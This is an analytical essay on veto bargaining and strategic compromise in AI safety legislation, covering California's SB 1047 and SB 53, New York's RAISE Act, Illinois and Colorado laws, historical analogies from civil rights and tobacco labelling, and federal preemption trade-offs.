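Harry Truman vetoed Republican tax cuts three times during a single Congress. By the time the Republicans had a version that could win an override, they had reduced the cut for the wealthiest Americans. They made their concessions to the legislators whose votes they needed for a two-thirds majority, and Truman never agreed to the bill.

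Vetoes have become less frequent since then, and more of the bargaining now happens through threats. *Veto Threat Bargaining with a Bicameral Congress* examines 844 bills that presidents threatened to veto. More than three-quarters died in Congress, and presidents signed 133 of the 186 that reached them. Threats may well have persuaded Congress to soften some of these bills. But the high failure rate is weaker evidence that threats work than it seems, since 58 percent of unthreatened bills that passed one chamber also failed.

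These results all concern presidents. Cameron and McCarty wrote in 2004 that researchers still had much to learn from the 50 states, whose veto rules and electoral systems differ. Applying the results to a governor is reasonable but requires extrapolation.

### Vetoes for an audience

Groseclose and McCarty (2000) offer the second explanation in *The Politics of Blame*. In their model, Congress knows what the president will sign, but voters do not know how extreme the president is. Congress wants voters to see the president as extreme, while the president wants to look moderate. Congress may pass a bill that it knows the president will veto, even though both sides would prefer some compromise to the status quo.

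Congress gains from provoking a veto only if voters are unsure about the president's views, since they would learn nothing from the veto if they already knew them. The president must also care more about the policy, relative to public opinion, than Congress does. Otherwise Congress would rather have a law than a campaign issue.

Groseclose and McCarty used data from 1956 to 1992 to test one prediction, that vetoes hurt a president's popularity. They found that approval fell by about two percentage points after the veto of a major bill, roughly twice the effect of a one-point drop in GDP.

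That result shows that provoking a veto could be worthwhile, but not how often Congress does it. Gilmour's *Sequential Veto Bargaining and Blame Game Politics as Explanations of Presidential Vetoes* offers a more direct test. On the day a bill passed, observers should have expected a veto if Congress was provoking one, but been uncertain about the bill's fate if Congress had misjudged the president.

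Gilmour read news coverage of vetoed bills from six Congresses under divided government. Among the more important bills, observers considered 30 vetoes certain, the president had clearly threatened another 17, and only 13 were uncertain. To check whether the coverage was reliable, Gilmour also looked at 86 significant bills that became law. Journalists had not called a veto certain for any of them, and the president had an outstanding threat against only one.

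This is good evidence that most important vetoes in those years were not mistakes. It is weaker evidence that Congress was trying to provoke them, because Congress might also have passed bills it expected the president to veto in order to satisfy a committed group of supporters or to record its members' positions.

Cameron counted only five clear cases of provoked vetoes between 1945 and 1992. In *Vetoes, Bargaining, and Boundary Conditions* (2012), he still considered them special events, since most vetoes are too obscure to have an audience. But he suggested that researchers had given too little attention to vetoes aimed at a small, attentive group instead of the general public. AI policy has several such groups, including technology investors, safety researchers and company staff.

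### SB 1047 and the 2024 veto

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The original bill required developers to decide, before training a very large model, whether they could rule out hazardous capabilities. If they could not, they had to adopt safeguards, including the ability to shut the model down. They also had to certify their compliance to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, under penalty of perjury.

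In July, Anthropic told legislators that it would support the bill only if they amended it. It wanted the state to focus on developers that caused a catastrophe or posed an imminent risk of one, and to let developers decide what their safety plans contained. Courts would then consider the quality of a developer's plan when judging whether the developer had taken reasonable care. Anthropic also asked legislators to drop the Frontier Model Division, the rules on how cloud providers priced computing power, and the requirement that those providers check their largest customers.

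Wiener announced a set of amendments on August 15. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which sponsored the bill, lists them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*:

- The state could impose civil penalties only for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.
- Developers had to take "reasonable care" to prevent critical harm, a familiar standard in negligence law, instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that they would prevent it.
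- The Frontier Model Division disappeared, and its main tasks went to an existing agency under a nine-member board.
- The perjury clause and the uniform pricing rule disappeared.
- Anyone who spent less than $10 million on computing power to fine-tune an existing model would have no duties under the bill.

These changes gave Anthropic much of what it had asked for, though the bill kept the duty to check cloud customers. Some other amendments made the bill stricter. Developers now had to publish their safety plans, with redactions, instead of only sending them to the state. Rules for auditors became binding, and auditors who knowingly misrepresented their findings could face penalties.

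Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs, but that the company was not certain. After conceding so much, a sponsor might have expected a full endorsement.

The bill's other supporters included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk, and some employees of the leading AI companies. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it, as did Nancy Pelosi and several other Democratic members of Congress from California. The Assembly passed the bill in late August with more than the 41 votes it needed, but fewer than the 54 needed to override a veto. The Legislature had not overridden a veto in more than four decades.

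*SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the later bill, reproduces much of Newsom's veto message. Newsom agreed that the state should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting and said that California might need its own rules if Congress did nothing. But he objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models, though smaller, specialized ones might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model, whether or not the setting was risky. He wrote that any law should rest on empirical evidence about where the technology was going.

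These objections do not all point toward a weaker bill. Covering small but dangerous models would have made the law broader.

### How SB 53 differed

Newsom commissioned a report from a group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley. Li had publicly criticized SB 1047 before the veto. The report, published in June 2025, recommended disclosure by developers, incident reporting, whistleblower protections and independent evaluation.

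Wiener built SB 53 around it. In July 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed adding yearly outside audits from 2030 to check whether a company was following its own safety plan, according to the committee's analysis. It also proposed that developers disclose whether they could shut down a model, but it would not require them to have that ability.

The committee's September analysis describes how the bill had changed "to address opposition concerns." It no longer required audits, and the maximum civil penalty had fallen from $10 million to $1 million. The heaviest duties now began at $500 million in yearly revenue instead of $100 million. Whistleblower protection no longer covered contractors, including outside auditors and people hired to test models for dangers. The Attorney General had lost the power to update the definition of a large developer, and a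 state department would instead make recommendations to the Legislature.

A less conspicuous change narrowed incident reporting. In July, any unauthorized access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, counted as a critical safety incident. By September, it counted only if it led to death or injury, so a company would not have to report the theft of its best model if nobody had yet been hurt.

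Some changes were concessions to industry, but one broadened the definition of catastrophic risk by lowering the threshold from 100 deaths or serious injuries to 50. The bill also required large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of internally used models, in exchange for keeping the assessments out of public view.

The table compares the bill that Newsom vetoed with the one he signed.

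| Provision | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million in training cost | Over 10²⁶ operations, with the main duties only for developers above $500 million in revenue |
| Safety duties | Adopt safeguards before training, including a shutdown capability, and take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report with each new model |
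| Power over release | Developers may not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | None |
| Liability | The Attorney General can seek damages, including punitive damages | No new liability for harm, only penalties for breaking the law's own duties |
| Audits | Yearly, by an outside auditor | None |
| Maximum penalty | 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30 percent for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |
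| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
| Whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Employees who work on safety risks, with an anonymous internal channel at large developers |

For a model trained with $200 million of computing power, SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of $20 million for a first violation, 20 times the maximum in SB 53. But SB 1047's penalty would have applied to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat, while a company can incur SB 53's just by failing to publish a document.

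Anthropic endorsed SB 53. In a letter that the committee quotes, the company argued that disclosure was better than the previous year's "prescriptive technical mandates." It said that the leading developers already published safety plans but might cut back under competitive pressure, and that the law would prevent this by holding them all to the same standard. Many safety organizations also registered support, including the Future of Life Institute and Redwood Research, though the committee warned that some groups might not have had time to respond to the September amendments.

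A law that makes existing practice compulsory protects against backsliding but may not make anyone safer than they are now. As Americans for Responsible Innovation objected, SB 53 would even let a company comply with an empty plan. The committee's analysis describes the enforcement as much more lenient than SB 1047's. It also notes that the audit requirement had followed the expert group's emphasis on independent evaluation, so removing the requirement moved the bill away from the report it was supposed to implement.

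Business groups still objected, partly on safety grounds. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association argued that a revenue threshold would miss small companies with dangerous models. They cited the Chinese developer DeepSeek and the expert report, which had cautioned against such thresholds. They also called a $1 million fine excessive for what might be a paperwork error and wanted at least 60 days to correct violations.

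Whether SB 53 traded away safety depends on what else could have become law. It dropped almost all of SB 1047's powers to make a developer change its behavior, but it did not weaken the law California had after SB 1047 was vetoed.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, by wide margins in both chambers. It was stricter than the final version of SB 53. The bill barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and gave them 72 hours to report a safety incident. The maximum penalty was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. SB 1047's percentages would have produced the same amounts for a model with $100 million in computing costs.

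New York governors often sign a bill after legislative leaders agree to pass specified changes, called chapter amendments, in the next session. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on these terms in December 2025.

Hochul obtained a text that largely follows California's. Her version drops the ban on deploying unreasonably risky models, limits the main duties to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and lowers the maximum penalties to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The sponsors kept the 72-hour deadline and gained an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. The law's duties begin in January 2027.

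This procedure weakens the legislature's position. In the earlier example, a legislature at 6 facing a governor at 4 can pass 6, because a flexible governor prefers that to the status quo. If the governor can answer "change it to 4 or I will veto it," the legislature has to decide whether to believe the threat. A flexible governor would be worse off vetoing 6 than signing it, so a legislature that knew the governor's ideal point would refuse. A legislature that suspects the governor is tough may well agree, since 4 is 2 away from its own ideal point and the status quo is 5 away.

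Illinois's law of July 2026 went further on audits than California's or New York's. Its audits begin two years before California's would have under the July 2025 version of SB 53, and its auditors have much the same task that California considered and dropped. Its incident deadline and higher penalty for repeat violations match New York's.

The audit requirement that California's sponsors gave up in September 2025 became law in Illinois within a year, with OpenAI's endorsement. Companies may have objected less to audits once they already had to write and publish the plans that auditors would check. Illinois's law is the strictest of the three on verification, but it did not restore SB 1047's ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, so developers still decide whether to release a model.

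### How far the model fits

The basic pattern in California matches Cameron's model. The Legislature passed a demanding bill, the governor vetoed it, and the next bill, which included large concessions, became law. The vetoed bill was also important enough for its sponsor to bring back, as the model would predict.

By Gilmour's test, the Legislature more likely misjudged Newsom than deliberately provoked his veto. Newsom had not said whether he would sign SB 1047 when the Legislature passed it, and observers were divided. Wiener and Newsom are both Democrats, so Wiener's party had little to gain from making the governor look extreme. It is harder to dismiss the possibility that Newsom himself vetoed the bill partly to impress technology companies and investors, who were following it closely.

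The size of the concession fits Cameron's model less well. The model predicts that important bills will return with relatively small concessions, but SB 53 dropped SB 1047's release ban, shutdown requirement and damages for harm. Newsom's public reasons do not fully explain SB 53's content either. He had criticized SB 1047 for focusing on the largest models, but he signed SB 53, which kept the same computing threshold and added a high revenue threshold.

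The model also has no equivalent of the expert report. In the model, the legislature learns about the governor from vetoes and speeches. Newsom instead commissioned a detailed public document, which gave Wiener a guide to what Newsom might accept. The report also made a second veto more awkward, since Newsom would have been rejecting a bill based on advice he had asked for. This could explain why one veto was enough.

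A sponsor can make a concession to win votes in the legislature or to get the governor's signature, and only the second is veto bargaining. The clearest example is New York's RAISE Act. Governor Hochul's changes came after both chambers had passed the bill by wide margins, so the sponsors did not need them to win votes.

The changes from SB 1047 to the first version of SB 53 were probably also meant for the governor, because the Legislature had already passed SB 1047, the stronger bill. The purpose of the August 2024 amendments to SB 1047 is unclear. Calvin attributes them to conversations with industry, academics and open-source developers, and they came before the Assembly's final vote, but they might equally have been a failed attempt to head off a veto.

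The September 2025 cuts are the hardest to classify. The committee attributes them to opposition concerns but doesn't say whose support the sponsors needed. It had approved the bill by 10 to 0 in July, which suggests that the sponsors were not short of votes. The Senate's earlier vote of 37 to 0 is weaker evidence, because it came before the Assembly committee added the audits. The sponsors may have feared another veto, or wanted business groups to lobby less against the bill.

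The public record is not enough to settle this, because it does not include the private negotiations among Wiener, the governor's office and the companies. By signing SB 53, Newsom showed that he preferred it to no law, but he might also have signed a stronger bill, such as one with audits from 2030 and a $10 million penalty. He might also have signed something like SB 53 in 2024, in which case the attempt at a stronger law left California without any rules for frontier models for another year. Or he may have signed a law only because the veto had committed him to one, after he told the public that safety protocols "must be adopted."

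## Accepting a weaker rule now or waiting

If this were the only vote, the advocates at 9 should take the disclosure bill at 3 over the status quo at 1. But a law normally stays in force until someone replaces it, so today's bill becomes the status quo for the next negotiation. Advocates who control the agenda then could get only 5 if the bill had passed, but 7 if it hadn't. If they expect to be stronger next time, they could lose more than they gain by accepting the bill now.

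### A calculation over two periods

Suppose the disclosure bill needs the advocates' support to pass, and they have one chance to accept it. In a second period, they set the agenda with probability *p*, and otherwise nothing changes. The second period counts *d* times as much as the first, perhaps because it lasts longer or AI systems will be more dangerous by then.

If the advocates accept, they lose 6 now. Later they lose 4 if they set the agenda and reach 5, or 6 if they do not, for an average of 6 − 2*p*. Their total loss is 6 + *d*(6 − 2*p*). If they wait, they lose 8 now, and later 2 if they set the agenda or 8 if they do not, for a total of 8 + *d*(8 − 6*p*).

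Accepting is better when *p* is below 0.5 + 0.5/*d*. If the two periods count equally, the advocates should accept unless they are certain to set the agenda next time. If the second period counts three times as much, they should accept when *p* is below two thirds. The threshold never falls below one half, however much the second period counts, so in this example advocates who think they probably won't set the agenda next time should accept the bill.

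The risk of a disaster during the wait changes the result only to the extent that the weaker law would reduce that risk. Suppose a disclosure law would cut the chance of a disaster by 5 percentage points, and the advocates count the disaster as a loss of 40. This adds 2 to the expected loss from waiting and raises the threshold for *d* = 3 to five sixths. Someone who thinks that publishing safety plans prevents nothing should add zero, however dangerous they think AI is.

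A weak law can also make a second one harder to pass, because companies that have paid to comply with it may resist a new one and legislators may consider the subject closed. If this rules out any second law, the threshold falls to four ninths. But incident reports might persuade the pivotal member to want 5 instead of 4. The advocates could then go from 3 to 7, which is as much as they would have got by waiting, so they should accept the weak law no matter what their chances are.

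The original calculation assumes the offer disappears if the advocates refuse it. If they can still get the same bill later when they fail to set the agenda, they lose much less by refusing it.

| Assumption, with *d* = 3 | Accept if *p* is below |
|---|---|
| Original example | 2/3 |
| Waiting adds a loss of 2 from preventable harm | 5/6 |
| The weak law blocks any later law | 4/9 |
| The weak law moves the pivotal member from 4 to 5 | Any value |
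| The same bill will be on offer again | 1/3 |

Who makes the offer also matters. Between 1 and 9 on this scale, any gain for the advocates is an equal loss for the opponents at 1. In the original example, opponents who can choose whether to offer the bill at 3 should therefore do so only when *p* is above the threshold, which is exactly when the advocates should refuse it. The pivotal member wants the bill whether or not the advocates set the agenda later, because that member loses 1 in each period with the bill and 3 without it. The advocates therefore have less reason to suspect an offer from the pivotal member than the same offer from committed opponents.

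### When preferences and power shift

*Dynamics of Policymaking* (Buisseret and Bernhardt 2017) summarizes an early model of lasting laws that David Baron published in 1996. In the model, legislators with fixed preferences bargain repeatedly over a policy on a line, and each law remains the status quo until they replace it. Policy may move in either direction for a while, but it gradually converges on the median member's ideal point, which would be 4 in the hypothetical chamber. Advocates would therefore not be stuck with a disclosure law at 3 for long, but they could not keep a law at 7 either.

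Preferences about AI are unlikely to stay fixed. In *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo*, Dziuda and Loeper (2016) study two players who repeatedly choose between two policies, such as a loose rule and a strict one. The policy changes only if both players agree. Changing circumstances shift both players' preferences each period, but one player always leans further toward the strict rule than the other.

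In an example from the 2011 version of the paper, Dziuda and Loeper suppose that both players prefer the same policy on average, one strongly and the other barely. The players want different policies in 34 percent of periods but vote for different policies in 77 percent.

This happens because players who agree can change the status quo, so it matters only when they disagree. The less strict player knows that they will want the loose rule in any future disagreement, so they defend it even in some periods when they would rather have the strict one. The other player does the reverse. Each player's stubbornness makes the status quo last longer, which gives the other more reason to be stubborn. The 2016 paper shows that players with almost identical preferences can reach complete gridlock if they care enough about the future.

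After a serious AI incident, a party wary of regulation might agree that the country needs strict rules for now, but vote against them because it expects the other party to block their repeal. This problem arises when two different people must consent to a change, as with a filibuster or a presidential veto. It doesn't arise when a chamber decides by simple majority and has a single pivotal member, who can reverse the decision at any time.

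Making a strict rule hard to repeal can therefore backfire. In Dziuda and Loeper's example with three voters, the loose policy is in force 69 percent of the time in the long run under simple majority rule. Requiring unanimity to drop the strict policy would lower that figure to 55 percent if voters thought only about the present. But voters who look ahead almost never agree to the strict policy, because they may not be able to undo it, so the figure rises to 99.96 percent.

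Buisseret and Bernhardt add uncertainty about who will hold power. In their model, an agenda setter who wants much more reform or much less makes an offer to a centrist pivotal member, and an election may replace either of them before a second round. Actors' losses grow with the square of the distance between the outcome and their ideal point, so they all especially want to avoid extreme outcomes.

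A reformer in this model may ask for less than they could get today. They may hope to face a more sympathetic pivotal member later, who will concede more if the status quo is still bad. They may also fear a backlash. If the law is at 7 and the pivotal member is at 4, opponents who gain control of the agenda can lower it to 1. They cannot weaken a law at 3, because the pivotal member already thinks it too weak. But if the next agenda setter and pivotal member probably won't agree on any change, the reformer should get as much as possible now, since it will last.

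Suppose an election forecast makes it more likely that the next pivotal member will be sympathetic and less likely that they will be hostile. Buisseret and Bernhardt find that reformers should respond by asking for less today only if their own chance of setting the next agenda exceeds ½ + *m*/(2*e*), where *e* is the reformers' distance from the centrist and *m* is the sympathetic or hostile member's distance from the centrist. If the reformers are four times as far from the centrist as that member is, their chance must exceed 62.5 percent.

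The same logic can lead opponents of reform to propose more reform than reformers do. In 1958, Britain's Conservative government introduced a bill to appoint people to the House of Lords for life, and the Labour party, which wanted far more change, bitterly opposed it. Forty years later, the Conservative politician Andrew Tyrie credited such reforms with saving the Lords from abolition. In 1969, left-wing Labour members led by Michael Foot helped defeat their own government's plan to curb hereditary members, partly because they feared it would make the chamber more legitimate. Most hereditary members kept their seats for another 30 years, and Parliament has never abolished the Lords.

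A 2009 dispute over a federal climate bill more closely resembles the dispute over weak AI bills. The bill would have limited greenhouse gases through tradable permits. A coalition called TheClean.org opposed it, fearing that a signing ceremony would persuade the public that the problem was solved. The bill passed the House but never became law, so nobody found out whether the fear was justified.

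A pivotal member who thinks ahead may also accept a bill they like less than the status quo to prevent a more extreme one later, or reject a bill they like because it would strengthen their opponents in the next round. A moderate legislator's vote on an AI bill therefore doesn't reliably show which rule they want.

### Sunset and review clauses

A sunset clause can resolve the advocates' dilemma in the two-period example. If the law expires before the second period, the advocates gain 2 now and give up nothing later, so they should accept it rather than wait, whatever their chances. But because the temporary law may lapse, they should prefer it to a permanent law at 3 only if *p* is above one half.

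Dziuda and Loeper's model supports sunset clauses for a related reason. If the status quo resets automatically, an agreement cannot weaken anyone's position later, so the players can vote for what they currently want. Dziuda and Loeper mention 24 American states that automatically end certain agencies unless legislators renew them. But they suspect that if legislators had to negotiate a sunset clause for each bill, those negotiations could revive the same conflict.

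Oh's *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* argues that renewal of a temporary law depends on whether key legislators can tolerate the permanent policy that would return at expiry, not on the temporary policy itself. A temporary AI disclosure law could have majority support in the Senate and still lapse if 41 senators were content with no law and filibustered its renewal.

Evidence on whether sunset clauses help bills pass is mixed. Sponsors may add them to bills that are already in trouble, which would make the clauses look less effective than they are. To correct for this, Fagan and Bilgel (2015), in *Sunsets and federal lawmaking*, used the number of children a legislator had to predict who would include a clause. They estimate that a sunset clause raises a bill's chance of becoming law by 60 percent on average, but by only about 20 percent for the bills that actually had one.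 These estimates are valid only if family size affects a bill's chances in no other way, which is hard to verify.

Underhill and Ayres (2022), in *Sunsets Are for Suckers*, ran a randomized experiment with 1,639 American adults. Each participant read about a liberal, conservative or neutral law on drug overdoses or the health of Medicaid patients. Some laws had no sunset clause, some had an ordinary one, and some would expire depending on an evaluation. The clauses did not increase support overall. They made liberals more willing to support conservative laws, but did not make conservatives more willing to support liberal ones.

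The participants were members of the public and neither topic was AI, so legislators bargaining over a frontier AI bill might respond differently. Still, the experiment is a reason not to assume that a sunset clause will win over conservative opponents.

The law's supporters give up less with a review clause. It requires someone to reassess the law but leaves it in force, so the next negotiation still starts from 3. A scheduled review could help the advocates by putting the subject back on the agenda, which increases *p*. In the states, reviews usually accompany sunset dates. Baugus and Bose, in *Sunset Legislation in the States*, report that these dates typically come every four to twelve years, and that legislative staff or auditors recommend whether to end, change or keep the law. Even four years would be a long wait to correct a rule on frontier AI.

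### A stepping stone: civil rights from 1957 to 1964

People who favor accepting weak laws often cite the Civil Rights Act of 1957, the first federal civil rights law since Reconstruction. The reference article *Civil Rights Act of 1957* describes two large concessions that Senate Majority Leader Lyndon Johnson agreed to in order to prevent a filibuster. He gave up Part III, which went beyond voting rights to segregation more broadly and which many liberals considered the bill's most important provision. He also accepted jury trials for people charged with criminal contempt under the law, so in the South all-white juries would judge officials who had kept Black citizens from voting.

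Supporters of civil rights disagreed about whether to back the bill. According to the National Archives' *Jackie Robinson, Civil Rights Advocate*, the baseball player Jackie Robinson, the labor leader A. Philip Randolph and the diplomat Ralph Bunche thought it too weak and urged President Eisenhower to veto it. Time's *Overwhelming Moderation* describes a private meeting at which Roy Wilkins of the NAACP and eight others considered whether to support it. Slate recounts that many activists who had wanted to kill the bill and start again eventually decided it was better than nothing.

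The law created a Commission on Civil Rights with the power to investigate. Its first sworn complaint, in August 1958, came from Black residents of Gadsden County, Florida, who said threats were keeping them from voting. Over the next year, the commission received complaints from 29 counties in eight states and held hearings in all of them. Martin Luther King's organization used the hearings to recruit people for voter registration drives. In September 1959, the commission published a 668-page report that called for federal registrars wherever local officials were preventing Black citizens from registering.

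The commission was temporary, and its two-year renewal came up five days after the report. Two leading segregationists, Senators James Eastland and Strom Thurmond, fought the renewal. Slate attributes the commission's survival partly to Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev's arrival the next day, when a Senate fight over racial equality would have embarrassed the country.

This is good evidence that a weak law can help people build the case for a stronger one. Supporters of AI disclosure laws hope for something similar, but the state AI laws rely mostly on what developers report about themselves, while the commission had its own investigators and heard from the victims.

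It is harder to show that the 1957 law led to the much stronger Civil Rights Act of 1964. Eisenhower rejected federal registrars, and Congress did not provide for federal examiners until 1965. Police violence against demonstrators in Birmingham and the murder of Medgar Evers spurred civil rights groups to organize the 1963 March on Washington. According to the National Archives, the more than 250,000 marchers wanted more effective protection than the acts of 1957 and 1960 had given them. The U.S. Capitol Visitor Center also credits pressure from activists, the new bill President Kennedy sent to Congress, and Johnson's decision as president to make it a priority with helping to pass the 1964 act.

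Robert Caro, Johnson's biographer, made a more modest claim when he told Smithsonian Magazine that the strength of the 1957 bill did not matter, because Black Americans needed to know that the Senate could pass a civil rights bill at all. In the two-period example, this would mean that the law increased *p*. The law also did little to reduce the demand for more, because it left segregation in schools and restaurants almost untouched.

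### A lock-in: the cigarette label of 1965

In 1964, the Surgeon General concluded that smoking caused lung cancer in men, and officials at every level of government began calling for limits on cigarette marketing. The next year, Congress passed a law that required a mild warning on each pack. The law also barred states from requiring a health statement in advertisements for cigarettes that carried the label. This is an example of preemption, in which a higher level of government overrides or bars the laws of a lower one. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act and Preemption Revisited* (2009), the law also barred the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) from requiring warnings in advertisements until the end of June 1969.

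The FTC proposed such a warning in May 1969, as this ban was about to expire. Congress then passed a second law that strengthened the label and, according to the CDC's summary, prohibited cigarette advertising on television and radio. But the law also extended the ban on FTC warnings by two years and barred the states from imposing any health-based restriction on cigarette advertising or promotion, not just from requiring statements.

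In 1992, the Supreme Court ruled that the wider clause blocked some lawsuits claiming that cigarette advertisements should have carried clearer warnings. The 1965 wording would have allowed those lawsuits. In 2001, the Court relied on the clause to strike down a Massachusetts rule against outdoor cigarette advertising within 1,000 feet of a school or playground. In 2009, Congress gave states back some control over the time, place and manner of cigarette advertising, but not its content (Counsel Stack, *15 U.S.C. § 1334 (Preemption)*).

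*Compromise or Capitulation?*, a critique of the 2009 law, calls the tobacco companies the long-run winners of the 1965 compromise. The warning labels gave them a defense in court against smokers who sued. The study *The Policy Dystopia Model* finds that tobacco companies first try to defeat a proposal, then to delay or weaken it. They also try to make later rules harder to pass, which the study calls "foreclosing the legislative space".

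The lock-in from the weak 1965 law was only partial. A major new restriction, the broadcast advertising ban, followed only four years later. The damage was mainly in the area that Congress had closed to the states, which could still prohibit sales to minors and smoking in public places. In an article by Friedman for the History website, the historian Allan Brandt calls the 1965 rules very weak but says they showed that the political system could regulate a powerful industry.

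A preemption clause, which bars lower levels of government from making their own rules, can prevent the early experiments that would have persuaded a larger government to act. According to *State Preemption and Local Tobacco Control*, states have often adopted tobacco rules only after a critical mass of their communities had done so.

The 1957 law gave a new body the power to collect evidence, while the 1965 law took powers away from the FTC and the states. This difference probably explains more than each law's weakness does. Advocates considering a weak AI bill should therefore look closely at what it would stop others from doing.

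### How far the histories can be trusted

Two famous cases are not enough to estimate how often a weak law leads to a stronger one. People remember the 1957 act as a first step because the 1964 act followed, and few people study weak laws that led to nothing. Cases where a coalition refused a weaker law are even harder to count, because a failed bill leaves no statute to study.

Even in a large sample, a finding that strong laws usually follow weak ones might only reflect the growth of a movement. The same change in public opinion that makes a weak law possible may later produce a strong one, with or without the first law.

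*Process Sequencing Policy Dynamics* (2009) reviews research on policy development and finds plenty of evidence that policy in many fields stays stable for long periods and then changes in short bursts. If AI policy follows this pattern, *d* is large because each law lasts a long time, which makes a weak law a more serious commitment. But *p* is small because opportunities are rare. In the original example, even a large *d* cannot justify waiting unless *p* is above one half, so the small *p* favors accepting the weaker rule.

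### Colorado's strong first law

Advocates who win a strong law early may not be able to keep it. In May 2024, Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed SB 205, the first comprehensive state law on "high-risk" AI systems. It addressed discrimination in decisions such as those on jobs, loans and housing, and did not cover catastrophic risks from frontier models. The law would have required organizations using these systems to take steps to prevent discrimination, including some form of risk management, according to Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* (2026).

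Almost immediately after signing the law, Polis joined its main sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, and Attorney General Phil Weiser in a letter promising to revise it, according to KUNC's *Colorado’s fierce two-year fight over AI regulation ends with watered-down law* (2026). Business and consumer groups failed to agree on changes in the 2025 regular session or in a special session that August. The legislature then postponed the law from February to June 2026, and Polis appointed a working group with members from technology, business, labor and the legal profession.

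Meanwhile, Elon Musk's company x.AI challenged SB 205 in federal court, which temporarily blocked enforcement of the law on April 27, 2026 (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). Four days later, Rodriguez and his co-sponsors introduced SB 189, based on the working group's framework. It passed the Senate 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, and Polis signed it on May 14. SB 205 never took effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

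The new law mainly requires organizations to inform people. From January 2027, they must tell consumers when an automated system materially influences an important decision about them. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), someone who gets an unfavorable decision must receive, within 30 days, a plain explanation of the system's role and can ask for a human to reconsider the decision. Only the attorney general can enforce the duties this law creates. Until 2030, violators get 60 days to fix any fixable problem before facing legal action.

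Buisseret and Bernhardt's model helps explain the reversal. When a law is far stricter than the pivotal members want, its opponents can offer those members a change they prefer. In Colorado, the governor and the sponsor were also ready to back away from the strict law. The model also suggests that opponents with full control of the agenda could have replaced it with almost no law.

That did not happen, perhaps because labor representatives helped write the replacement. SB 205 may also have given consumer groups some leverage, since it was due to take effect unless the two sides agreed. The court order weakened that threat, and Weiser said he would not enforce SB 205 that summer while the replacement was pending, according to Lowenstein Sandler (2026). But the pressure to weaken SB 205 had begun two years earlier, so the lawsuit cannot be the whole explanation.

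Colorado still has more regulation of these systems than it had before 2024. No one can know whether a milder bill in 2024 would have led to a stronger law by now, or to the same one sooner. Rodriguez told CBS News that SB 205 was "pretty aggressive" and that he may have been slightly ahead of his time.

A coalition of labor and consumer groups called SB 189 a good first step. Representative Javier Mabrey said it did "nowhere near enough" but voted for it because he thought some regulation was better than none. He has promised to make the legislature debate the subject again and wants consumers to be able to sue. Davis Wright Tremaine cautions that x.AI's lawsuit could delay even the weaker law.

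## Trading state powers for a federal safety law

Colorado's lawmakers bargained over how strict one law should be. Since 2025, federal policymakers have also debated whether states may keep regulating AI developers at all. Safety advocates and technology companies disagree about both questions, but each side cares more about a different one. They could therefore make a trade in which the companies accept federal safety duties and the advocates accept preemption of state laws.

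### When a package helps both sides

Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that a safety group values federal duties on frontier developers at +6 and the loss of state powers at −4, compared with no federal law. An industry group values the duties at −3 and the loss of state powers at +5.

| Outcome | Safety group | Industry group |
|---|---|---|
| No federal law | 0 | 0 |
| Federal duties only | +6 | −3 |
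| Preemption only | −4 | +5 |
| Both together | +2 | +2 |

If each group can block a bill it dislikes, neither the duties nor preemption will pass alone, but the package leaves both groups 2 better off. Both gain because their priorities differ. A safety group that put the loss of state powers at −7 would reject the package.

A trade between two groups can also hurt a third. A child-safety organization that relies on state laws might value frontier duties at only +1 and preemption at −4. The package would be worth −3 to this organization, which the safety group may need as an ally.

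Each side must also trust that it will get its half of the deal and keep it. An amendment can remove one half before the bill passes, an agency can fail to enforce it, or it can expire while the other half stays in force. Preemption is easier to deliver than federal duties because a company can ask a court to block a state rule as soon as the federal law takes effect, while the duties need regulations, staff and a government willing to sue. If preemption is certain but the duties take hold only with probability *s*, the safety group's expected payoff is 6*s* − 4, so it should prefer the law only if *s* is above two thirds.

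Refusing is also risky, as in the two-period calculation. Suppose that after a refusal the safety group has a probability *p* of winning the duties without preemption and a probability *q* of getting preemption without the duties. It should refuse a reliable package only if 6*p* − 4*q* is more than 2. This requires *p* to exceed one third if *q* is zero, and one half if *q* is one quarter. Much of the argument among safety advocates in 2026 was in effect about the size of *p*.

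### Preemption with nothing in return

The first federal attempt to block state AI laws offered the safety side nothing in return. In May 2025, the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved a budget provision for a ten-year moratorium on those laws. The National Consumer Law Center's coalition letter, *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), called the provision's scope sweeping. Opponents quoted in Common Sense Media's *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate to Let States Enforce AI Safety Laws* objected that it took away state protections without adding any federal ones.

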